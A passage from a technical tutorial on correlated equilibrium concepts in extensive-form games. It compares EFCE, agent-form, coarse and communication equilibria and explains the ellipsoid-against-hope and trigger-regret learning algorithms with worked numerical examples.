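A second chain, EFCE ⊂ AFCE ⊂ AFCCE, leads to the agent-form versions. A device that is an EFCE is not always an AFCE, because a deviating agent can use later recommendations and a deviator in an EFCE cannot. Suppose a player can take a payoff of 1 at once or enter a guessing game that pays 1.5 if their choice of heads or tails matches an opponent's. The device recommends taking the 1, but it also draws matching instructions for the guessing game. Entering is worth 0.75 without those instructions and 1.5 with them, so the device is an EFCE but not an AFCE. Replacing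 the player's instructions for the guessing game with a fixed choice, such as heads, makes it an AFCE. The outcome stays the same because obedient players never reach the guessing game. The same replacement works in general, so every outcome of an EFCE is also an outcome of an AFCE.

The converse is false, as the contractor from the earlier example shows. Suppose the device tells the contractor to decline every job and to walk away if the client demands a discount, and it tells the client to demand one. Changing a single move gains nothing. A contractor who bids on an easy job but still walks away earns 0, and agreeing to a discount makes no difference if the contractor never bids. The device is therefore an AFCE in which no work gets done. But a contractor who both bids on easy jobs and agrees to the discount earns 2 on half of all jobs, or 1 on average. The device has a gap of 0 as an AFCE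 but a gap of 1 as both an EFCE and an NFCCE, so an AFCE need not be either.

The opposite inclusion also fails, although *Computing Optimal Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Sequential Games* lists every NFCCE as an AFCE. Cheval and colleagues give a counterexample with two players who each choose d, s or ℓ without seeing the other's choice. If anyone chooses d, both get 2. If both choose s or both choose ℓ, they get 0. If one chooses s and the other ℓ, the player who chose s gets 5 and the other gets 1. Suppose a device tosses a coin to decide which player is told to choose s and which ℓ. Each player then gets 3 on average by obeying. A player who refuses in advance can get at most 2.5, by always choosing s, so the device is an NFCCE. But a player who is told to choose ℓ would get 1 by obeying and 2 by choosing d, so the device is not an AFCE.

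### Testing a given device

Suppose we have a device, given as a list of combinations of plans with their probabilities, and want to test whether it is an equilibrium. We go through every situation in which a player has to decide. An NFCE has one such situation for each plan the device might recommend to a player. An EFCE has one for each information set and each action the device might recommend there. An EFCCE has one for each information set, and an NFCCE has one for each player. The test has four steps in each situation.

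1. Keep the draws in which the player's own recommendations lead to this situation.
2. For each leaf the player could still reach, add up the probabilities of the kept draws in which the other players' plans allow play to get there. Multiply the sum by the probability of the chance moves on the way and by the player's payoff.
3. Find the player's best continuation by working back from the leaves, as for any best response. For the agent-form versions, compare only the actions at the current information set and use the recommended moves after that.
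4. Subtract the total that the player gets by obeying.

The result is the gain from disobeying in that situation, already weighted by the probability that the situation arises. The EFCE test gives the following totals for the password device in the hiring game.

| Situation | Obeying | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Strong applicant told to send the eager letter | 1 | 0 |
| Weak applicant told to send the eager letter | 0.75 | 0.75 |
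| Company told to hire after an eager letter | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| Company told to reject after an eager letter | 0.75 | 0 |

The four situations with the generic letter have the same totals. No alternative beats obedience, so the gap is zero. The totals for obedience also add up to the expected payoffs of 3.5 and 6.5, which is a check on the arithmetic.

In the NFCE test, the applicant receives one of four plans, each with probability 1/4. If a plan gives both types the same instruction, obeying gives the best possible total, 5/4 = 1.25. In the two plans where the instructions differ, obeying gives 2/4 = 0.5 and copying the strong type gives 1.25. The applicant gains 0.75 from each of these two, so the gap is 1.5.

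The longer a player has to wait for information, the more demanding a device's recommendations can be. Suppose we change the password device so that it gives weak applicants the password only one time in six and the wrong letter otherwise. The applicant's expected payoff falls to 2.5 and the company's rises to 7.5. An applicant who refuses the device before learning their type can also expect 2.5 by always sending the same letter, so the new device is an NFCCE. But an applicant who knows they are weak expects 1 from obeying and 3 from picking a letter at random.

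| Version | Gap if weak applicants get the password half the time | Gap if they get it one time in six |
|---|---|---|
| NFCE | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| EFCE and AFCE | 0 | 2 |
| EFCCE and AFCCE | 0 | 1 |
| NFCCE | 0 | 0 |

The extensive-form and agent-form versions have the same gaps here because each player moves only once.

These figures assume that a player responds to every recommendation in the most profitable way. Many papers on learning use a smaller measure, in which a player can react to only one trigger. *Faster No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated and Coarse Correlated Equilibria* (2022) defines approximate equilibria with single trigger deviations. By that measure, the second device has an EFCE gap of 1 instead of 2, because a weak applicant gains 1 after being told to send the eager letter and another 1 after being told to send the generic one. Both measures give the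 same set of exact equilibria. For an EFCE, the full gap is at most the single-trigger gap times the number of the player's sequences.

For an NFCE the discrepancy can be much larger, because a player may have exponentially many plans. If the device recommends each of a billion plans equally often, a player could gain 1 on average by deviating after every recommendation, but only a billionth by deviating after just one of them. Cheval and colleagues use the measure for single recommendations in their 2026 paper on whole-plan equilibria, but only as an intermediate step towards an exact equilibrium. The meaning of a reported ε therefore depends on which deviations it covers.

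The same paper by Cheval and colleagues shows how to write the third step of the NFCE test as a set of linear inequalities, so if a list of combinations fails the test with its current probabilities, a linear program can determine whether other probabilities on the same list would pass.

### Devices that listen

In all six versions, the device only sends messages. In 1986 Françoise Forges and Roger Myerson each published work on devices that also receive them. *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2022) describes such a device for game trees. On each turn, the player whose turn it is sees their information set and sends the device a message. The device replies based on all the messages it has received so far from all the players, and the player then chooses an action. The arrangement is a communication equilibrium if no player can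 gain by changing what they report or how they act.

The revelation principle implies that it is enough to consider devices that recommend actions after the players report everything they know. It must then be in each player's interest to report honestly and follow the recommendations.

A device that receives reports from the players can pass information from one to another. Suppose one player sees the result of a coin toss and another has to guess it, and both get 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise. If the device draws its recommendations independently of the result, the players get at most 1/2 on average in any of the six versions. But if the first player reports the result to the device, it can recommend the right guess to the second, and both get 1 every time.

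But players can also lie. In the hiring game, a weak applicant could report being strong and then follow the device's recommendations for strong applicants. Since both types want the job, both must get it with the same probability, and the argument that ruled out hiring in an NFCE applies again. So every communication equilibrium of this game gives the applicant 0 and the company 6.

This result shows that the EFCE assumes a weak applicant cannot open the envelope meant for a strong one. Either the device must observe which information set the player has reached, or something else must stop the player from opening the wrong envelope. If the device has to rely on the player to report the information set, the payoffs of 3.5 and 6.5 cannot be achieved.

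Forges and Frédéric Koessler studied an intermediate case, the certification equilibrium, in which players can prove some of what they report. In what Zhang and Sandholm call a full-certification equilibrium, players can stay silent but cannot lie. A device for the hiring game could then recommend hiring only applicants who prove they are strong. This gives the applicant 2 on average and the company 8.

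Zhang and Sandholm show that an EFCE corresponds to a device with imperfect recall, which cannot use what it has learned from one player when it advises another. They argue that a rational mediator with a memory would use this information, so many applications that researchers describe with correlated equilibria should use communication or certification equilibria instead. Their examples include marketplaces that help a buyer and a seller agree on a price, and ridesharing companies that know more than any one driver. These alternatives also have a computational advantage, since finding the best communication equilibrium takes polynomial time but finding the best correlated equilibrium in a tree is NP-hard.

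### Which version fits a situation

The hiring game gives a different result for each arrangement. The table's NFCCE, EFCE and certification rows are for the devices discussed above, and other devices can give other payoffs.

| Arrangement | Applicant | Company |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant sees the whole plan first (NFCE) | 0 | 6 |
| The applicant reports their type without proof (communication equilibrium) | 0 | 6 |
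| The applicant sees only the recommendation for their own type (EFCE) | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| The applicant commits before learning their type (NFCCE) | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| The applicant can prove their type (full-certification equilibrium) | 2 | 8 |

An NFCE requires the least of the device, which only has to message the players once, before play. It suits players who will be out of reach during the game, or who could easily find out their later recommendations early. An NFCE also remains an equilibrium if the device reveals less than planned, because every NFCE is an EFCE. An EFCE may stop being an equilibrium if the device leaks later recommendations early, as the hiring game shows.

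An EFCE requires a device that stays in contact with the players throughout the game, or envelopes that players can open only at the right moment. An online platform that runs the game can meet this requirement because it tracks where each player is in the game and can send each recommendation when it is due. But the platform also receives information from all the players, so its designer should consider whether to use that information in the recommendations.

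The coarse versions depend on players committing to the recommendations, which they can do by signing a binding contract or by handing control to software that carries the recommendations out. If players can still back out after hearing a recommendation, a coarse equilibrium does not guarantee that they will obey. With the second hiring device, a weak applicant who is free to disobey would always send the letter that the device did not recommend, and would get the job five times out of six instead of one time out of six.

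The point at which players commit can greatly affect the highest total payoff they can reach. Farina and colleagues computed this maximum under three of the versions for several two-player games. In the smallest instance of Sheriff, a game in which a smuggler and a customs officer bargain over a bribe, it was 9.08 for an EFCE, 9.57 for an EFCCE and 13.64 for an NFCCE. In three larger instances, the maximum was the same for EFCE and EFCCE, and 3.2 to 3.6 higher for NFCCE. Four instances of the board game Battleship followed the same pattern, while in the card game Goofspiel all three versions had the same maximum. In Sheriff and Battleship, most of the benefit came from having players commit before the start of play, and having them commit to one move at a time added little or nothing.

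The agent-form versions suit organizations whose members act separately, such as a firm where one employee decides on bids and another handles discounts. An AFCE is too weak when a single person or program controls all of a player's moves. In the contractor example, it does not rule out a profitable deviation that takes only two changes.

### Whether players can trust the device

All these notions require a device that every player trusts, which players in conflict rarely have. A dishonest device could draw from a different distribution than the one it announced or leak one player's recommendation to another. The players can learn little from a single draw about whether the device is honest.

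A correlation device, or mediator, doesn't need the power to enforce its recommendations, because following them is in each player's own interest as long as the device works as announced. With whole-plan recommendations, it also gets no information about what happens in the game. The other versions require more trust. Under an EFCE, the device may get information about where each player is in the game, and under a communication equilibrium the players tell it everything they know. The device's operator may also have its own interests. Zhang and Sandholm allow for this by giving the mediator a payoff function and looking for the equilibrium that is best for the mediator among those that every player is willing to obey.

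Players can sometimes do without a mediator. Imre Bárány showed in 1992 that four or more players can produce correlated recommendations by talking privately before the game. In 2000 Yevgeniy Dodis, Shai Halevi and Tal Rabin described a cryptographic protocol that lets two players do the same, provided neither has enough computing power to break the encryption. These methods replace a device that gives all its recommendations before play. Replacing one that gives them during play is harder, because someone other than the player has to keep each envelope closed until the right moment. If the company held the applicant's envelopes in the hiring game, a strong applicant would have to prove their type to the company to open the right one, so the letter would no longer matter.

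Players who meet repeatedly can also use the record of their past play in place of a device. Aumann's 1987 interpretation needs no device either, but it fits whole plans best. For an EFCE, players would have to receive their private information piece by piece during the game, each piece only at the information set where it applies.

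## Computing one equilibrium when the whole tree is known

Every game tree with perfect recall has an EFCE, because it has a Nash equilibrium and every Nash equilibrium is an EFCE. But a Nash equilibrium is hard to find. The polynomial-time method for finding an EFCE works for any number of players and with chance moves. It grew out of work on games that are large because they have many players, each of whom moves once and has only a few actions. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2008), in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games*, named their algorithm for such games "ellipsoid against hope".

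### Prices on deviations

In such games, the linear program for a correlated equilibrium has exponentially many unknowns x(s), one for each combination s, but few obedience constraints. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden drop the condition that the probabilities sum to one and maximise their sum instead:

maximise Σₛ x(s), subject to x(s) ≥ 0 and

Σ x(s) · (uₚ(s) − uₚ(j, s₋ₚ)) ≥ 0 for every player p and every pair of actions i and j.

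The sum in the constraint runs over the combinations in which player p receives the recommendation i, and (j, s₋ₚ) is the same combination with j in place of i. Setting every x(s) to zero satisfies all the constraints. Multiplying any other solution by a large enough number makes the objective as large as we like, and dividing the solution by the sum of its entries gives a correlated equilibrium. So the objective is unbounded exactly when the game has a correlated equilibrium.

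Every linear program has a dual, with one unknown for each constraint of the original and one constraint for each unknown. Here the dual has an unknown yₚ(i→j) ≥ 0 for each deviation, which we can think of as a price. It asks for prices such that, at every combination s,

Σₚ Σⱼ yₚ(sₚ→j) · (uₚ(j, s₋ₚ) − uₚ(s)) ≥ 1.

Whatever the device recommends, the players' gains from disobeying, each multiplied by its weight in the dual program, must add up to at least 1. By linear programming duality, the original program is unbounded exactly when no such weights exist.

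### Why the priced gains cancel

For any choice of dual weights, the players can randomize independently so that the expected weighted gain is exactly zero. A solution to the dual would make the weighted gain at least 1 at every outcome, so its average could not be zero. The dual therefore has no solution. This argument goes back to 1989, when Sergiu Hart and David Schmeidler used it to prove, without relying on Nash's theorem, that correlated equilibria exist.

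Take a player with two actions, who plays them with probabilities x₁ and x₂. Let V₁ and V₂ be the expected payoffs of the two actions against the other players' lotteries. The player's expected priced gain is

x₁ · y(1→2) · (V₂ − V₁) + x₂ · y(2→1) · (V₁ − V₂) = [x₁ · y(1→2) − x₂ · y(2→1)] · (V₂ − V₁).

The bracket is zero if x₁ = y(2→1) / (y(1→2) + y(2→1)). In Chicken, suppose the weight is 3 for switching from yield to dare and 1 for switching from dare to yield. The first driver should then yield with probability 1/4. If the second driver yields half the time, yielding is worth 4 to the first driver and daring is worth 3.5, so the weighted gain is ¼ · 3 · (−0.5) + ¾ · 1 · 0.5 = 0. If the second driver behaved differently, V₁ and V₂ would change, but the two terms would still cancel.

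With more actions, collect the terms that contain the expected payoff Vₖ of action k. Its coefficient is

Σᵢ xᵢ · y(i→k) − xₖ · Σⱼ y(k→j).

If the player kept switching actions at random, at rates equal to the prices, the first sum would be the rate at which probability flows into action k, and the second term would be the rate at which it flows out. A stationary distribution of this process makes the two rates equal for every action. At least one always exists, and we can find it by solving a system of linear equations. The calculation uses only the prices, so the same lotteries work for every game with the same lists of actions. The players must randomise independently, because otherwise V₁ and V₂ would depend on the recommendation the player received.

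### From a failed search to an equilibrium

The dual has few unknowns but exponentially many constraints, so the ellipsoid method suits it. This method keeps an ellipsoid that must contain a solution if one exists, and tests its centre. If the centre violates a constraint, that constraint rules out one side of the ellipsoid, and the method draws a smaller ellipsoid around the rest. The method needs only a separation oracle, which is a procedure that finds a violated constraint for each centre, rather than the full list of constraints.

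The cancelling lotteries provide such an oracle. Averaging the dual constraints over the lotteries gives an inequality that every dual solution would have to satisfy. At the current values of the dual variables, its left side is 0 instead of at least 1, so the method can use it to cut the ellipsoid. After a polynomial number of steps, L, the ellipsoid is too small to contain a solution. This was certain from the start, hence the algorithm's name, but by then the search has produced L sets of lotteries whose inequalities contradict each other. Combining these sets of lotteries with suitable weights gives an equilibrium.

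Matching pennies shows where the weights come from. Each player chooses heads or tails, and player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. Let a and b be the dual variables for player 1's switches from heads to tails and from tails to heads, and let c and d be the corresponding variables for player 2.

| Combination (player 1, player 2) | Dual constraint |
|---|---|
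| heads, heads | 2c − 2a ≥ 1 |
| heads, tails | 2a − 2d ≥ 1 |
| tails, tails | 2d − 2b ≥ 1 |
| tails, heads | 2b − 2c ≥ 1 |

Any three of these constraints have a common solution, but adding all four gives 0 ≥ 4. The equal weights in this sum, scaled to 1/4 each, are the probabilities of the game's only correlated equilibrium. In general, a weighted sum of the constraints rules out all nonnegative prices if no price has a positive coefficient in the sum. A price's coefficient is the average gain from the corresponding deviation when the device draws combinations with those weights, so this condition is the same as obedience.

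A second, much smaller linear program, with L unknowns and the original obedience constraints, finds the weights. To use the resulting device, we draw one of the L sets of lotteries according to the weights and then draw each player's action independently from that set. The tutorial chapter *Ellipsoid Against Hope* uses the minimax theorem to explain why suitable weights exist. For every choice of dual variables, at least one of the L sets proves that choice infeasible, so a single mixture of the sets proves every choice infeasible. If one set of independent lotteries did this alone, it would be a Nash equilibrium.

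### Two conditions, and the one that plans violate

The algorithm runs in polynomial time under two conditions. The game must be of polynomial type, meaning that the number of players and each player's number of strategies are polynomial in the size of the game's description. It must also have the polynomial expectation property, meaning that a polynomial-time procedure can compute each player's expected payoff when all players randomise independently.

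Suppose 100 people in a network each choose one of two actions, and each person's payoff depends on their own choice and those of three neighbours. There are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of actions but only 200 dual variables, and each person's expected payoff is a sum over 16 cases. Both conditions therefore hold. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden show that they also hold for congestion games, scheduling games and several other families.

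A game tree satisfies the second condition, since one pass over the leaves gives every player's expected payoff, but it violates the first when strategies are whole plans. In five rounds of Chicken, each player has 2³¹ reduced plans and about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ ways to replace one plan with another, each of which needs its own dual variable. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden excluded such games and expected them to require radically different methods. In November 2026, Anagnostides and colleagues still listed the complexity of finding an NFCE in a game tree as open.

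### One price for each deviation in the tree

An EFCE needs far fewer dual variables, because players can react only to the recommendation they have just received. *Computing an Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium in Polynomial Time* (Huang and von Stengel, 2008) uses this to adapt the algorithm to trees. Its program still has one unknown for each combination of plans, but extra unknowns let it describe the equilibrium with a polynomial number of constraints.

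We can derive constraints of this kind from the best-response recursion. Let t stand for the event that the device recommends action a at information set I. Write O(t) for the total that the player gets by obeying from there on, weighted by the probability of getting there. Write G(t, j, b) for the weighted payoff from the leaves that a disobedient player reaches after action b at information set j without another choice. Both are linear in the device's probabilities. The extra unknown v(t, j) stands for the value of the best continuation from j. The constraints are

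O(t) ≥ v(t, I)

v(t, j) ≥ G(t, j, b) + Σ v(t, j′),

where the second line applies to every action b at every information set j that the player could reach from I onwards, including I itself. The sum runs over the player's next information sets j′ after b. Together, these inequalities do the work of the maximum in the recursion, so they force obedience to be at least as good as the best plan of the player's own.

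In the dual, each of these constraints has a variable. Because the extra unknowns can take any sign, the dual variables for the actions at each information set must add up to the variable for whatever led there. These are the same equations as in the sequence form, so a set of dual values describes a list of trigger deviations, each with a total weight and a randomised continuation. Five rounds of Chicken require 7,054 dual variables per player.

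The oracle again must find independent strategies under which the weighted gains sum to zero. In the building example, suppose these weights apply to the contractor on an easy job.

| Recommendation | What the contractor does instead | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | Bids, and agrees to any discount | 1 |
| Bid | Declines | 3 |
| Agree to a discount | Walks away | 2 |

For "decline", the flows balance if 3 · x(bid) = 1 · x(decline), so the contractor should bid with probability 1/4. The sequence "bid, agree" gains 1 · ¾ from the first deviation and loses 3 + 2 = 5 times its own weight to the other two, so its weight is 0.15. After bidding, the contractor should therefore agree to a requested discount with probability 0.15/0.25 = 0.6. Suppose the client always asks for a discount, and the contractor gets 2 by agreeing and 0 at every other ending. The gains from the three deviations, multiplied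 by 1, 3 and 2 respectively, are then 1.5, −0.9 and −0.6. They add up to zero, as they would for any other behaviour by the client.

Huang and von Stengel proved that such a behaviour strategy exists for every set of balanced prices and can be computed in polynomial time. The rest of the method is unchanged. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Exact Φ-Equilibria in Polyhedral Games* (Farina and Pipis, 2024) gives a simpler explanation of why the gains cancel. Applying all the deviations in proportion to their prices maps one strategy to another, and this mapping is linear in the sequence weights. It has a fixed point, a strategy that it leaves unchanged, and a player who uses that strategy gains nothing on average from the priced deviations. The same reasoning covers some larger sets of deviations. Farina and Pipis also point out that the oracle only needs to return a good enough response. Finding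 the combination that refutes the prices most strongly can be NP-hard.

### Making the answer exact

Stein, Parrilo and Ozdaglar (2010), in *Exchangeable equilibria contradict exactness of the Papadimitriou-Roughgarden algorithm*, found a gap in the original proof. The ellipsoid method can prove a program infeasible only if it starts with a large enough ellipsoid and stops at a small enough volume, and both thresholds depend on the size of the numbers in the constraints. Averaging over lotteries produces constraints with longer fractions than the originals. A search that rules out all solutions to the full dual may therefore not rule out solutions to the L averaged inequalities. A larger starting ellipsoid does not help, because it requires more precise rounding, which produces even longer fractions.

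Their counterexample has three players, who each choose 0 or 1. Each player receives the sum of all three choices, except that everyone gets nothing if all choose 1. The game is symmetric, and if the search starts symmetrically, every set of lotteries it produces assigns the same lottery to each player. The only equilibrium that is a mixture of such sets has each player choose 0 with probability 1 − 1/√3, or about 0.42. This number is irrational, so an algorithm that works with fractions cannot return it. Stein and his co-authors showed that a modified version of the algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the game and log(1/ε).

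Jiang and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games*, restored the exact result by replacing the lotteries with single combinations of actions. Their oracle starts from the cancelling lotteries and, for each player in turn, fixes an action that keeps the expected priced gain at or below zero. Such an action always exists, because a player's actions cannot all be worse than their average. The final combination violates its own dual constraint, so the method can cut with an original constraint and the numbers do not grow.

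In matching pennies, suppose the search has found the first three constraints in the table and tries the weights a = 2, b = 0, c = 3 and d = 1, which satisfy them. Under the stationary distributions, player 1 always chooses tails and player 2 chooses heads with probability 1/4. The weighted gain is 2 at (tails, tails) and −6 at (tails, heads), which averages to ¾ · 2 − ¼ · 6 = 0. The oracle returns (tails, heads), whose constraint cannot be satisfied together with the first three.

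For an EFCE, the oracle fixes one move at a time, going through the information sets instead of the players. A final linear program then finds probabilities for the collected combinations of plans, which gives an exact EFCE with support polynomial in the size of the tree. With the constraints above, the program for five rounds of Chicken has a solution that uses at most 14,109 of the 2⁶² combinations.

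### What the method offers in practice

The method produces an explicit list of combinations with exact probabilities, which anyone can check with the EFCE test described earlier. Every EFCE is also an EFCCE and an NFCCE, so the same list works for those versions too. The method also has an advantage at high precision. Reducing ε from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ doubles log(1/ε), but it multiplies 1/ε², the usual number of rounds for a learning method, by a million.

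However, the proven upper bound on the number of steps is very large. Jiang and Leyton-Brown's formula allows about 19 million steps for one round of Chicken, which has only four combinations of actions. They note that better estimates are possible and that they only set out to prove a polynomial bound. In Farina and Pipis's version, the bound grows with the seventh power of the number of prices, so doubling the number of prices multiplies the bound by 128. These are worst-case figures, but *Efficient Regret Minimization Algorithm for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* (2019) also describes the algorithm as known not to scale beyond small games.

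The user also has no control over which equilibrium comes out. In Chicken, the search can start with all dual variables at zero, where the oracle may return any combination. If it returns the one where player 1 yields and player 2 dares, the resulting constraint alone has no solution, and the final program may recommend this outcome every time. Player 1 then gets 2 and player 2 gets 7, although a better device would give each of them 5.25.

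The oracle no longer works when we add an objective, such as maximising total payoff. As Papadimitriou and Roughgarden explain, the right side of each dual constraint then depends on the payoffs at that combination, so a priced gain of zero no longer proves a violation. When all prices are zero, the oracle must decide whether any combination has a total payoff above a given threshold, which is NP-hard in many of the games they study. Jiang and Leyton-Brown suggest having the oracle favour combinations with high payoffs, but this does not guarantee a good equilibrium. Finding the best EFCE requires different linear programs, which stay small only for some kinds of tree.

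The method needs the whole tree, because each cut involves expected payoffs over all the leaves. It also needs a central computer to run the search, although players in simultaneous-move games can keep their payoff functions private. Hart and Yishay Mansour showed that a coordinator can send out the lotteries and ask each player only for their own expected gains, because the lotteries depend only on the dual variables. For larger trees, researchers generally prefer learning methods, which are not exact but need much less computation per step.

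## Learning an equilibrium by repeated play

Players can reach a correlated equilibrium without a device. If they play the same game many times and each learns from the results, the record of their joint play approaches an equilibrium, provided every player's regret shrinks. A practical way to compute an equilibrium is therefore to let programs play each other and use the record as the device's distribution.

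### From small regret to equilibrium

In round t, let aₜ be player i's plan and sₜ the combination of the other players' plans. After T rounds, we can build a device that picks one of these rounds at random, all with equal probability, and recommends the plans that the players used in it. If player i answers the recommendations with a deviation φ while the others obey, the player gains on average

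(1/T) · Σₜ (uᵢ(φ(aₜ), sₜ) − uᵢ(aₜ, sₜ)).

This is also the average amount that φ would have added to the player's payoffs during the T rounds. The most a player can gain against the device by using a deviation in a set Φ is therefore that player's Φ-regret, and the equilibrium gap is the largest Φ-regret of any player. The gap shrinks to zero if every player's regret does.

The proof doesn't depend on how the players chose their plans. For example, if three rounds of Chicken end in (yield, yield), (yield, dare) and (dare, yield), their outcomes match the distribution of the device in the first example, so both drivers have zero swap regret over those rounds.

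Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra established the link between regret and correlated equilibrium for matrix games in 1997, and in 2000 Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell found a much simpler learning rule that reaches a correlated equilibrium. Both results use internal regret, where a deviation replaces one particular action with another. The type of equilibrium that players reach depends on the set of deviations, and Gordon, Greenwald and Marks later introduced the deviations that lead to an EFCE.

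| Deviations in Φ | Equilibrium that the record approaches |
|---|---|
| Ignore the device and follow one fixed plan | NFCCE |
| Obey until reaching one information set, then follow a plan of one's own | EFCCE |
| Obey until one action is recommended at one information set, then follow a plan of one's own | EFCE |
| Replace whole plans by any rule | NFCE |

If the players randomise, the device draws their plans from the strategies they used in the chosen round, as with counterfactual regret minimisation. *Efficient Phi-Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games via Online Mirror Descent* (2022) states the result for EFCE in this form.

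The record supplies the device's probabilities, but players who want to use an EFCE from the record in one further game still need someone to draw a round and reveal each player's recommended moves at the right time. The theorem also guarantees only that the gap shrinks, so the record can keep drifting from one equilibrium to another.

### Trigger deviations in the sequence form

In a trigger deviation, a player who is recommended action a at information set j (the trigger) follows their own plan from j onward (the continuation). Under an EFCE, a player who disobeys receives no more recommendations, so a trigger deviation describes a single decision to disobey and everything the player does afterwards. Trigger regret is Φ-regret for the set of all such deviations. It bounds the record's single-trigger gap, which can be smaller than the full EFCE gap.

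Let τ be the sequence that ends with the trigger, and let q(σ) be the continuation's weight for a sequence σ that passes through j. In the sequence form, a trigger deviation sets the weights of τ and of all sequences that extend it to zero, and adds x(τ) · q(σ) to the weight of every σ that passes through j, where x(τ) is the weight of τ before the deviation. It does not change any other weight. For example, "walk away instead of agreeing" moves the contractor's weight on "bid, agree" to "bid, walk away".

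The new weights are linear in the old ones, so an average of several trigger deviations is also a linear map from strategies to strategies. This is useful because there are far too many deviations to treat separately. In five rounds of Chicken, a trigger at a player's first move has 2³¹ continuations, but any average of them is a single randomised continuation described by 682 sequence weights.

### An algorithm for trigger regret

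A learning method is uncoupled if each player uses only their own payoffs and what they observe of the others' play. *No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* gave the first uncoupled method that leads to an EFCE. The method runs one internal-regret learner and several external-regret learners at each information set, and its guarantee holds in the limit. In a later paper on uncoupled dynamics, the same four researchers (Farina and colleagues) gave a simpler algorithm with an explicit convergence rate.

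The simpler algorithm relies on a construction by Gordon, Greenwald and Marks, in which the player learns about deviations instead of strategies. In round t, a learner chooses a deviation φₜ, or a weighted average of several. The player then uses a strategy xₜ that φₜ leaves unchanged, so φₜ(xₜ) = xₜ. Afterwards the learner scores each deviation φ by the payoff that φ(xₜ) would have earned. Its external regret is therefore

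max over φ of Σₜ [payoff of φ(xₜ) − payoff of φₜ(xₜ)].

Since φₜ(xₜ) = xₜ, the second term is the player's own payoff, and the whole expression is the player's total Φ-regret. Any learner with low external regret over the deviations therefore gives the player low Φ-regret. Blum and Mansour's condition p = pQ is the same fixed-point condition applied to a list of actions.

For trigger deviations, each player goes through five steps in every round.

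1. For each trigger, a separate subtree learner proposes a randomised continuation from the trigger's information set onward. Counterfactual regret minimisation can do this job.
2. One further learner gives every trigger a weight. The weights are nonnegative and sum to one.
3. The player averages the trigger deviations with these weights, which gives a single linear map.
4. The player computes a fixed point of the map and plays it.
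5. The player works out what each sequence would have earned against the others' strategies. Each subtree learner receives these payoffs for its own subtree, multiplied by the weight x(τ) of its trigger. The learner that weighs the triggers receives the payoff that each proposed deviation would have brought.

Farina and colleagues compute the fixed point from the root down. When the computation reaches an information set, it has already set the weights of all earlier sequences. A trigger at this information set moves weight from its own action to the actions that its continuation plays. A trigger higher up removes a share of the weight from each action that follows it, and its continuation adds a known amount. The weights that balance these flows at every action are the stationary distribution of a process with one state per action, scaled to the weight of the sequence leading to the information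 set. Later information sets don't affect earlier ones, so the computation never has to go back.

### One round in the building game

Suppose every job in the building example is easy. The contractor then has two information sets, one for choosing whether to bid and one for answering a request for a discount. There are four triggers. Partway through a run, the learners might be in the following state.

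| Trigger | Running total | Weight | Proposed continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | 3 | 0.3 | Bid, and agree to 80% of requests for a discount |
| Bid | 1 | 0.1 | Decline |
| Agree | 4 | 0.4 | Walk away |
| Walk away | 2 | 0.2 | Agree |

Regret matching, the rule that counterfactual regret minimisation applies at each information set, sets the weights in proportion to the positive running totals of regret.

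Only the triggers "decline" and "bid" move weight at the first information set. The flows balance if 0.1 · x(bid) = 0.3 · x(decline), which gives x(bid) = 0.75 and x(decline) = 0.25.

At the second information set, let y be the weight of "bid, agree". It loses 0.1 · y because of the trigger "bid" and 0.4 · y because of the trigger "agree". It gains 0.2 · (0.75 − y) from "walk away" and 0.3 · 0.25 · 0.8 = 0.06 from "decline", whose continuation bids and then usually agrees. The balance is

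0.5 · y = 0.06 + 0.2 · (0.75 − y),

so y = 0.3. The contractor bids with probability 0.75 and, if the client asks for a discount, agrees with probability 0.3/0.75 = 0.4.

Suppose the client accepts half of all bids in this round and asks for a discount on the rest. A bid then earns the contractor ½ · 4 = 2 from acceptances, and agreeing to discounts adds ½ · 2 = 1. The contractor's expected payoff is 0.75 · 2 + 0.3 · 1 = 1.8. Each proposed deviation would have changed this payoff as follows.

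| Trigger | Gain from the deviation | New running total | Next weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | 0.25 · (2 + 0.8) = 0.7 | 3.7 | 0.376 |
| Bid | −1.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Agree | −0.3 | 3.7 | 0.376 |
| Walk away | 0.45 | 2.45 | 0.249 |

The gains, weighted by 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2, add up to zero, as they must at a fixed point. Regret matching normally subtracts this average before updating its totals, but subtracting it here has no effect.

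The subtree learners also update. For the "decline" learner, all payoffs are multiplied by 0.25. At the second information set, agreeing is worth 0.25, walking away is worth 0, and the learner's current mixture, which agrees 80% of the time, is worth 0.2. The learner adds 0.05 to its total for agreeing and subtracts 0.2 from its total for walking away. At the first information set it already bids every time, so its total for bidding stays the same and its total for declining falls by 0.7.

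In the next round, the trigger "bid" has no weight, so no weight moves from bidding to declining and the contractor bids with probability 1. The client runs the same algorithm with two triggers, "accept" and "ask for a discount". The record stores both players' strategies for the round together as one entry.

### What a round costs and how many it takes

For a player with |Σ| sequences, each round of learning takes on the order of |Σ|² steps, plus the time to find one small stationary distribution for each information set. In five rounds of Chicken, each player has 683 sequences, so |Σ|² is about 470,000. The learners keep 7,054 running totals per player, the same as the number of dual variables in the ellipsoid method. Ordinary counterfactual regret minimisation keeps 682.

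The total regret of the combined learner is at most the regret of the learner that weighs the triggers plus the largest regret of any subtree learner. From this, Farina and colleagues prove that a player's total trigger regret after T rounds is at most

2 · D · |Σ| · √T,

where D is the range of the payoffs. If the players draw one plan per round instead of recording their lotteries, sampling adds at most D · √(8T · log(1/δ)) with probability 1 − δ. Dividing by T gives a bound on the single-trigger gap that shrinks like 1/√T.

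With payoffs scaled to a range of 1, the five-round game needs about 19 billion repetitions to guarantee a gap of 0.01, compared with 2.3 billion for external regret and about 5 × 10¹⁴ for swap regret. These are worst-case bounds.

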